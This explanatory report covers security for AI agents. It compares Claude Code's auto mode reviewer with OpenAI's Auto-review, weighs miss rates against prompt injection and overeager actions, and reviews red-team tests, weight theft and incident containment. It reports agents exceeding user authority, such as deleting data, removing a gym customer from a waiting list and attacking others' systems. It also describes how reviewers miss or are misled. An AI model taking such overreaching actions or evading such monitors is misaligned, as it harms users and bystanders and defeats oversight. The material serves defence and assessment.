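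1. Fixed rules. Reading and searching files needs no review, and the user's own rules can allow or refuse other actions. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the reviewer.
2. Edits inside the project. The agent can change most files in the project folder freely, since the programmer can inspect and undo these edits later.
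3. A fast check. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It answers "block" or "allow" in a single token, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. A slower check. If the fast check says "block", the reviewer goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The reviewer should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

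Before a sub-agent starts, the reviewer also checks the task the agent has given it, because the sub-agent will treat the agent's instructions as if they came from the user. A separate filter scans what the tools return and warns the agent about text that looks like a prompt injection.

### Why the reviewer doesn't get the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could write that the user had already agreed to a deletion and the reviewer might believe it. It also removes what the tools returned, since planted instructions arrive that way. If a file contains an instruction to send a password to an outside address, the reviewer sees the agent's attempt to send it, which the user didn't ask for, but not the file.

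A reviewer that doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. When Anthropic tested including the explanations and tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

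According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer now also receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also receives information about whether there are any.

The missing tool results would be a serious problem for the accounts agent. Requests to change a supplier's bank details arrive by e-mail, which the reviewer wouldn't see. It would see only the company's standing instruction to pay suppliers and a tool call containing a new account number. Honest and fraudulent changes would look the same, so the reviewer would probably block all ten changes each day, or allow them all if the company had authorised such changes in general.

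### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the table counts | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

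The slower check removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the fast check, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases. The data theft figure comes from far more cases, but all of them were artificial.

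In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

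### How many blocks are correct

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The 20 is invented, but the error rates are Anthropic's.

- Dangerous actions caught: 20 × 0.83 ≈ 17
- Dangerous actions missed: 20 × 0.17 ≈ 3
- Harmless actions blocked: 9,980 × 0.004 ≈ 40

About 29% of blocks are therefore correct (16.6 ÷ (16.6 + 39.9)). This share depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are.

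| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 40 | 4% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 29% |
| 200 | 166 | 34 | 39 | 81% |

A programmer can tolerate 29%, because the agent usually only has to try again after a wrong block. It would be more of a burden for a security team that investigated every block. The fast check alone would be far worse, since it would block about 848 harmless actions to catch 19 dangerous ones.

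A count of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm the reviewer prevented, because some blocks are false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". That may be right, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would put a block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 tool calls.

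### When control returns to a person

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. False alarms should rarely trigger the higher limit, because the reviewer would have to check about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to wrongly block 20.

The limits matter because a blocked agent can try again. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the reviewer will often reject a similar command for the same reason. A blocked agent may also switch to something harmless.

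The person may be a weaker check than the reviewer, as 1,053 testers were in an Anthropic experiment. A user who knows the reviewer has just blocked three actions may be more careful, but the experiment didn't test that. For data theft, Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

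In an unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask for approval. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached a limit. Its current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so it can keep trying.

### Independent tests on harder cases

Auto mode does much worse when the user's request leaves the limits of the task unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such requests to maintain software systems, and it took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer because they were edits inside the project. Of the 160 that did, the reviewer let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

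Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests, and they say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, which came from ordinary work. The 81% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use. It does show that exempting project edits from review is risky in jobs where editing a file can do as much damage as running a command.

The text of a command may also not show what it will do. The same rebuild command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on two benchmarks that include dangers of this kind.

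| Arrangement | Tasks ending in harm, 682 varied tasks | Tasks ending in harm, 102 tasks with hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Auto mode with its reviewer replaced by Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and passes the resulting changes to a reviewing model. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper wrongly blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions of the 102 tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode's own reviewer.

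These tests didn't use auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and an OpenAI model reviewed its actions. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, so the first two rows aren't a clean comparison. The last two rows differ only in the reviewer, so they are more convincing evidence of the advantage of observing effects. However, observing effects depends on being able to undo the action. Caper switches off the network because it can't retrieve data that has already left, and it couldn't reverse a bank transfer either.

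### Apollo Research's tests

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, for a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, and held others back. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

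The held-out attacks are the better test, because Anthropic could not tune the reviewer to them. The improved reviewer caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. If the earlier version missed 12% of this set too, the improved reviewer's miss rate would be about 8% (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02), so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

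Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks or say whether the improved reviewer also blocks more harmless actions. It warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The 7% also isn't evidence that the 17% has improved, because the two figures come from different kinds of cases.

### Why the flagged sessions aren't a randomised trial

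Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

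Users chose which sessions ran in auto mode, rather than having the mode assigned at random, and they may have used manual approval for more dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), for example, a Gusto engineer says that he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is as safe as auto mode.

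The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose both methods had the same total number of sessions, but the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have had more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each group.

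Some differences could bias the result the other way. For example, sessions in auto mode may be longer, which leaves more chances for something to go wrong. The comparison is mildly encouraging, mainly because the gap appeared at every level of severity, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its programming agent, in April 2026. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it, such as using the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times, whereas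 manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out. When the injection tests also included deleting or altering data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious. They give no sample sizes. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

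The table compares the two designs, using Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, most edits inside the project, and actions that the rules allow | Anything the sandbox and rules allow |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the project's instructions and most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results |
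| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user | Codex stops its current turn |

The reviewer in Codex can use the tool results to check where a job number came from, and it can look up missing facts itself. But it also reads text that an attacker may have planted, and explanations from the agent that might persuade it. The published figures don't show which choice is better, because Anthropic's 17% comes from real cases and OpenAI's 9.7% from synthetic ones. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a newer version of Auto-review, so the April results may be out of date.

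OpenAI's use of a sandbox is the more important difference. If the reviewer wrongly approves one request, the sandbox still limits everything the agent didn't ask about. Claude Code users can get a similar benefit by running auto mode with its sandbox. Neither arrangement does much to prevent damage inside the project. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their benchmarks would never have reached it for review.

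### Should a person still approve each action?

Anthropic has grown more confident in auto mode over the year. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* called it a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs still started with manual approval, as did sessions under Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

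The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommended on 11 August keeping a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor agent actions". It was responding to a news report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The notice doesn't mention automated reviewers, so it isn't a direct reply to Anthropic, and it gives no figures on how often human approval works.

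Anthropic's evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that auto mode is safer than a person clicking through a long series of commands. An independent survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), is consistent with this claim. It found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking closely. Those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were no more careful overall about approving its actions. The answers are self-reported, and the correlations are modest.

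Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Most of the evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic or companies it paid, including an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which no prompt injection succeeded. A lower rate of harm per action also doesn't guarantee less harm in total. Anthropic says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, so people may give it much more to do.

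ASD's advice is weak if it means asking a person to approve every action, because people who get too many requests miss most of the dangerous ones. Even in the gym case, approval would have helped only if the request had made clear that another customer would lose her place. ASD's advice is stronger for the actions it particularly emphasizes, those that affect other people or outside services, because the person harmed has no chance to object beforehand and the user often can't undo the action.

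Adding a person to an automated review doesn't always improve the decisions. In Yan's study, people approved almost half of the unwanted actions that a model had flagged for them. Blocking all ten flagged actions would have stopped every unwanted one, but also three that the user needed. This is limited evidence from one small simulation, but it suggests that when a model is fairly sure an action exceeds the request, it should block the action and let the user override the block.

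The two sides differ less in practice than in their recommendations. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. According to Vorwerck, some customers also make exceptions for what the agent sends to other people. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve e-mails or Slack messages. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples don't show how common such exceptions are.

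A company that wants exceptions like these should write them as fixed rules. In Claude Code, such rules can require a person's approval even in auto mode. The accounts agent needs one that sends every change of bank details to the clerk with the phone. An automated reviewer would add little for routine invoices, because the payment system already checks the supplier, the account and the contract price. It could be more useful for unusual requests that no rule covers, such as splitting a bill between two orders, provided the payment limits still apply when the reviewer is wrong.

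## Building and testing security before release

The payment limits, the sandbox and the approval screen protect the accounts agent only if the company has built them correctly. A mistake is much easier to fix on a test copy than after the evening's bank transfers. The company also depends on a model and tools that other firms make and keep changing, so security work starts with the first list of requirements and continues with tests after each update.

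### Four sets of guidance and their status

None of the four main documents on secure AI development binds an ordinary private company, although a customer can write any of them into a contract. The most detailed is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which NIST published as SP 800-218A. It adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general framework for secure software and gives each task a high, medium or low priority. It covers building a model and integrating it into other software, but not deployment or operation. NIST lists it as final but is revising the general framework, and announced a first draft of the revision in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment*.

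The UK-led guidelines of November 2023 also cover deployment and operation. CISA (2023), which issued them jointly with the UK's NCSC, says they contain "suggestions and mitigations" and are mainly for providers of AI systems.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a finished European standard. It builds on the UK-led guidelines and a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI (2025) describes the earlier April 2025 specification as 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable ones across five phases of a system's life. The Estonian standards catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports, so following it is probably not an official way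 to show compliance with the AI Act.

The fourth document doesn't really exist yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the web page of a project that will select controls from NIST's general security catalogue and adapt them to AI. In January, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October the page still offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The volume on agents comes last in the planned order. (The odd title follows a September executive order that makes federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

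### Requirements and suppliers

A security requirement is useful only if a test can show that the system breaks it. "The agent must handle payments securely" is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether the system meets the requirement that "no task can pay an account that is not on the register". Threat modelling produces most requirements of this kind. Booth and colleagues suggest that a customer and its suppliers agree in writing who is responsible for each practice and how each party will prove that it has done its part. An assessor should ask for a list that gives every requirement an owner and a test.

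Booth and colleagues also suggest checking that a model doesn't make significant security decisions without a person involved. An automated reviewer such as auto mode routinely does this, so a company that uses one should write down why it accepts the exception and which limits still apply when the reviewer is wrong.

The accounts agent's suppliers include the model provider and the makers of the PDF reader, the contract-lookup tool and the program that runs the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry of trusted outside components and an allow list that names both tools and versions. They refer buyers to the software bill of materials, which lists everything a product contains. They also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Otherwise, a supplier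 could get its tool chosen, or an attacker could get a malicious copy chosen, by praising it in the description.

Some developers offer directories of vetted tools, and Frontier Model Forum notes that a company can test other tools in a sandbox before giving them access to real data. A tool can change after either check, so the company can record a digest of the version it tested and refuse to run any version that doesn't match. A matching digest shows that the file hasn't changed, but not that it was safe to begin with.

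This doesn't work for a model the company reaches over the internet, because the company never receives a file to check. It has to rely on the provider to keep a named version unchanged and give notice before withdrawing it. The evidence to ask for is a component list that matches the running system, the test results for each component, and the contract term that covers changes to the model.

### Training data and model weights

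A company that trains or adapts a model has to protect the data it uses. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the data's source and integrity where possible, looking for signs of poisoning (data planted to change what the model learns), and recording which data have no known origin. If the company adapts a model using two years of its own invoices, any undetected fraudulent invoices would train the model to treat similar ones as normal.

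An adapted model may also repeat its training data. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and considering whether to restrict them to people who may already see that data. If the training set included supplier contracts, the marketing employee, who can't open those contracts, shouldn't have access to the model either. An assessor should ask for the record of data sources, including unknown ones, and the list of people who can use the resulting model.

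A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
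| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The size of a model's weights helps the defender because a limit on outbound data can make them slow to steal. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. If the servers that hold them can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 100 days, and somebody may notice in that time. The limit has to cover every network route out, and it doesn't stop anyone from carrying away a drive.

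Two-person authorisation means that no employee can copy or move the weights alone. Approval fatigue should matter less here than with a programming agent, because such requests ought to be rare. Booth and colleagues list measures to match to the risk, including approval by several people, encryption, digital signatures and machines with no network connection. They also suggest considering whether to prevent all human access to the weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it used both two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth. A record of outside testers trying to move a dummy file the same size as the weights would be better evidence than the company's own account.

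The company with the accounts agent doesn't hold the weights of the model it rents, so it can only ask the provider for this evidence.

### The program around the model

Much of the security-critical code in an agent system is ordinary software. Booth and colleagues recommend logging and checking everything that goes into and comes out of a model, and encoding it so that text cannot run as code. For example, a program that receives the amount "5.000" from an invoice should reject it as ambiguous and pass the invoice to a clerk, because the number means five thousand in Germany and five in the United States, and a model might guess.

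They also recommend that developers keep development, testing and live systems separate where possible, search each for passwords stored as plain text, and consider model file formats that make it harder to include malicious content. They advise checking all code before use, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

Booth and colleagues want the design reviewed by a qualified person who didn't work on it, and by automated checks. For the accounts agent, the reviewer should focus on the payment limits and the supplier register, because these controls have to work even when all the others fail. The assessor should ask for a list of the flaws found, the fixes, and the tests that confirmed each fix. If no flaws are listed, the assessor should also ask how long the review took, since it may have been too short to find any.

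### What an attack test should report

In attack tests, often called red teaming, people or software try to make the system fail. The cyber agencies recommend running these tests in a sandbox and varying conditions such as the tools available and the presence of other agents. They also recommend collecting several responses to the same prompt, because an agent that refuses once may comply the next time.

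Prompt injection results depend heavily on the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts, so a supplier could truthfully quote very different figures for the same model. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

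Frontier Model Forum notes that many security problems with agents have no standard benchmark, so two suppliers' success rates may not be comparable. An assessor should therefore ask for five details with any attack success rate:

- which tools or screens the agent was using;
- how many attempts each attacker had;
- which safeguards were on;
- who wrote the attacks, who paid for the test, and which model the attacks were developed against;
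- how many harmless tasks the protected agent failed to complete.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which text was planted to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or do similar harm, and ran each ten times. The table gives the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages, assuming every model faced all 720 attempts.

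| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average, or about 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the highest success rate, *p*, at which a test with no successes would still happen one time in 20. If all 720 attempts were independent,

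(1 − *p*)^720 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.4%.

But ten runs of one scenario may be little more than one test repeated ten times. If each scenario always gives the same result, only the 72 scenarios count:

(1 − *p*)^72 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Judging by the Opus 4.6 figures, repeated attempts seem far from independent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts, yet only 78.6% had succeeded after 200. Some attacks seem to fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed quickly. Testing 72 varied scenarios therefore reveals more than repeating a few scenarios 720 times would, but less than testing 720 different ones.

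The comparison with OpenAI has the same problem, because Anthropic doesn't report how GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes were spread across the scenarios. If they came from four or five scenarios that worked nearly every time, the 42-to-0 result is much weaker evidence of a gap between the companies than it appears.

The test is also weak evidence for auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded by about 69%.

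Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not in the results. The tested models therefore all faced attacks developed on a different model, whereas a determined attacker would practise on the model in use. Attacks developed on one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive, unless Anthropic had trained the newer models to resist whatever had worked on the older one. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, so it doesn't measure either product as a customer would use it. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one.

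Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, dated 27 August, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. The two results are compatible because, even if fewer than 4% of scenarios like those tested would succeed, an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it.

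None of the published results covers an agent that pays invoices, so the company has to run its own attack e-mails against its own agent. The tests should use copied records, with the payment limits on in one set of runs and off in another. The runs without limits show how much the company would depend on them.

### Widening the accounts agent's permissions in stages

Tests on copied records can't show everything that happens in daily use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent more access and independence in phases, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or withdraw them. The company might set conditions like these before the accounts agent starts work. A serious error here means paying the wrong supplier, paying the wrong amount or paying twice.

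| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Process old invoices and attack e-mails on copied records | No payment exceeds a limit, and few enough attacks succeed | None |
| Proposals | Suggest payments for the 190 routine invoices, which clerks prepare themselves | 3,000 suggestions in a row without a serious error | A failed attack test |
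| Small payments | Prepare up to 20 payments a day, of up to $2,000 each | 400 payments without a serious error | One serious error |
| Routine payments | Prepare payments for all 190 | None | One serious error, or an unexplained rise in refused requests |

The company should stop the agent altogether if money reaches an account that is not on the register, because that means the payment system's own check has failed. The clerk continues to handle changes to bank details at every stage.

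The figure of 3,000 comes from the same calculation as before. After 300 correct suggestions, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly two serious errors a day once the agent handles all 190 invoices. After 3,000, it is probably below 0.1%, or at most about one a week. Collecting 3,000 suggestions takes 16 working days and adds little work, because clerks already prepare every payment and the company only has to compare the two. If the agent makes an error, the company should find and fix the cause before restarting the count. Restarting without a fix until the agent gets a clean run by luck would make the figure meaningless.

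The "small payments" stage is meant to catch problems that can't appear when the agent only suggests payments, such as a payment entering the queue twice after a crash. It limits the agent to $40,000 a day, or 4% of the company's daily total. Its 400 payments are a biased sample because small bills tend to be simple, so finding no errors in them is only weak evidence that the agent can handle a $9,000 invoice with a partial delivery.

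A person should decide when an agent moves to the next stage, but its return to an earlier stage should be automatic. The cyber agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. Without such rules, a manager who has promised savings from the agent may delay restricting it.

The company also has to be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for doing so or for stopping the model's use, and considering how to continue the work by other means. If the provider has withdrawn the earlier version, the only alternative may be to process invoices by hand, which requires clerks who still know how.

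Anthropic also extended auto mode in stages, but its August announcement doesn't give a failure rate that would have delayed or reversed the change. An assessor should ask for the conditions for delay or reversal in writing, with a date showing that the company set them before it saw the results.

### Retesting after each change

A test result applies to the combination of model, instructions and tools tested. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model after retraining it or adding new data sources. They don't mention changes to prompts or tools there, perhaps because operating an agent is outside their scope. The company should also retest after those changes, since one new sentence in the standing instructions can change how the agent treats every invoice.

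| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything, starting from the test copy |
| New standing instructions | Attack e-mails and ordinary invoices |
| New or updated tool | The same, plus the tool's permissions and what it can reach from the sandbox |
| New payment limit or register rule | The rule itself, by sending it forbidden requests directly |

Attack success rates can differ greatly between models, even within one product line. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The company can't assume that the next model will also be safer, or that a safer model will still read German invoices correctly.

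Retesting is practical only if most of it is automatic. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a free test for programming agents, has 35 cases with planted instructions and 10 harmless cases. It runs in a container with no network connection and includes marked dummy secrets. The accounts agent would need a similar test that uses invoices.

A test of this size detects only large changes. If attacks succeed 5.5% of the time, 35 cases produce about two successes on average, and at 2.0% they produce about one. Random variation could easily hide that difference. The institute reports no false positives in any run, but with 10 harmless cases, the true false-positive rate for one model could be as high as 26%. The company could run a small test after every change and a larger one before each new model goes live.

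Developers also tend to fix whatever the test measures, so the company should keep some attack e-mails hidden from the people who write the agent's instructions, and replace those e-mails once they become known. The assessor should check that the versions named in the latest test report are the ones now running, because otherwise the report describes a different agent.

### Do these practices reduce incidents?

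Most of the advice in these documents rests on expert judgement. Booth et al. and the cyber agencies explain why each practice should help, but they don't compare incidents at organisations that follow the advice with incidents elsewhere. Adoption figures don't show whether a measure prevents incidents either. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, which shows that the company trusts it.

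Apollo Research's tests of auto mode are good evidence that repeated attacking, fixing and retesting makes a reviewer better at stopping synthetic attacks, but they don't show how many real incidents this process prevented.

The company could collect better evidence while it introduces the accounts agent. If it randomly chooses which half of its suppliers the agent handles first, it can compare serious errors per thousand invoices between the agent and the clerks. A few months would probably be enough to compare ordinary mistakes, but successful fraud is so rare that comparing fraud rates might take years.

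## Detecting and stopping a compromised agent, and what the 2026 incidents showed

Testing will not catch every failure, so the company also has to notice when the accounts agent goes wrong and be able to stop it. In 2026, several AI developers and testers had to detect and stop agents they were evaluating after the agents attacked other people's systems. Their published reports are the best available evidence on how such failures are discovered and how long people take to act.

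### Time to detection and time to containment

Time to detection runs from an agent's first unauthorised action until somebody recognises it as unauthorised. Time to containment runs from that moment until the agent can do no further harm.

Suppose the accounts agent queues its first false payment at 10:00, and the person on duty recognises it at 11:30 and stops the agent at 11:45. Detection took 90 minutes and containment took 15. The company loses no money, because it can cancel queued payments until the evening's transfers. If she recognises the problem at 20:00 instead, that day's false payments have already gone out. The company should therefore aim to detect failures while it can still undo them, which matters more than a low average detection time.

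Detection requires someone to read the alert promptly. The log should record when the first bad action, the alert, the decision to stop and the actual stop occurred, because the remedy for a long delay depends on which steps it falls between.

### Preparing to stop the accounts agent

An investigator needs a log that the agent can't alter. Each entry should identify the task, the running copy of the agent, the permissions in force, the tool call and its result, any approval, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The enforcement point sends each entry immediately to another machine, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent's explanations are also worth keeping, as unverified claims.

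The most useful alerts concern changes to identities and permissions. A monitor for unusual behaviour might flag 2% of the 200 daily tasks, or four a day, most of them harmless. But the accounts agent never needs a new account or wider permissions, so one such event justifies stopping it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

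| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something creates an account or key for the agent outside the invoice program | Stop the agent and page the person on duty |
| The agent's permissions, payment limits or policy change without a planned update | Stop the agent and page the person on duty |
| A request arrives with the agent's key from another machine | Cancel the key, stop the agent and page the person on duty |
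| One task produces several refused requests | Stop that task |
| One task runs far longer than usual | Stop that task and give the invoice to a clerk |

The company should name a person who may stop the agent, and a deputy for nights and weekends. Neither should need a manager's approval. If the person on duty can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, she should stop the agent. Stopping it for a false alarm does little harm, since clerks can prepare urgent payments by hand and the other suppliers can wait a day.

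She then works through these steps:

1. Stop new tasks and hold the payment queue.
2. Revoke credentials. Cancel the agent's grants, which also cancels those of its sub-agents, and replace every key the agent could have read. If one of those keys signs other credentials, replace it as well, because anyone who has a copy can keep issuing new ones.
3. Isolate the sandbox. Cut its network connection but keep the machine and its memory as evidence.
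4. Search the log for other tasks that used the same e-mail, tool or saved note.
5. Roll back. Cancel the false payments, restore the supplier register from a copy the agent couldn't write to, delete the notes it has saved since the first bad action, and start a fresh sandbox.
6. Notify outsiders, including the bank, any supplier whose prices leaked and the maker of any faulty tool. A lawyer should decide whether the company must also tell a regulator.
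7. Restart the agent at an earlier stage, and only after somebody has found the cause and the repair has passed the attack tests.

One command should carry out the first three steps, because a tired person may forget one. The company should also rehearse the procedure with a harmless planted event and time it. Some actions cannot be undone. The agent in the gym case that ASD described could not put the other customer back on the waiting list, so notifying the people affected may be the only remedy left.

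Defenders may need to prepare for an investigation before an incident occurs. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes trying to analyse an attacker's actions with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

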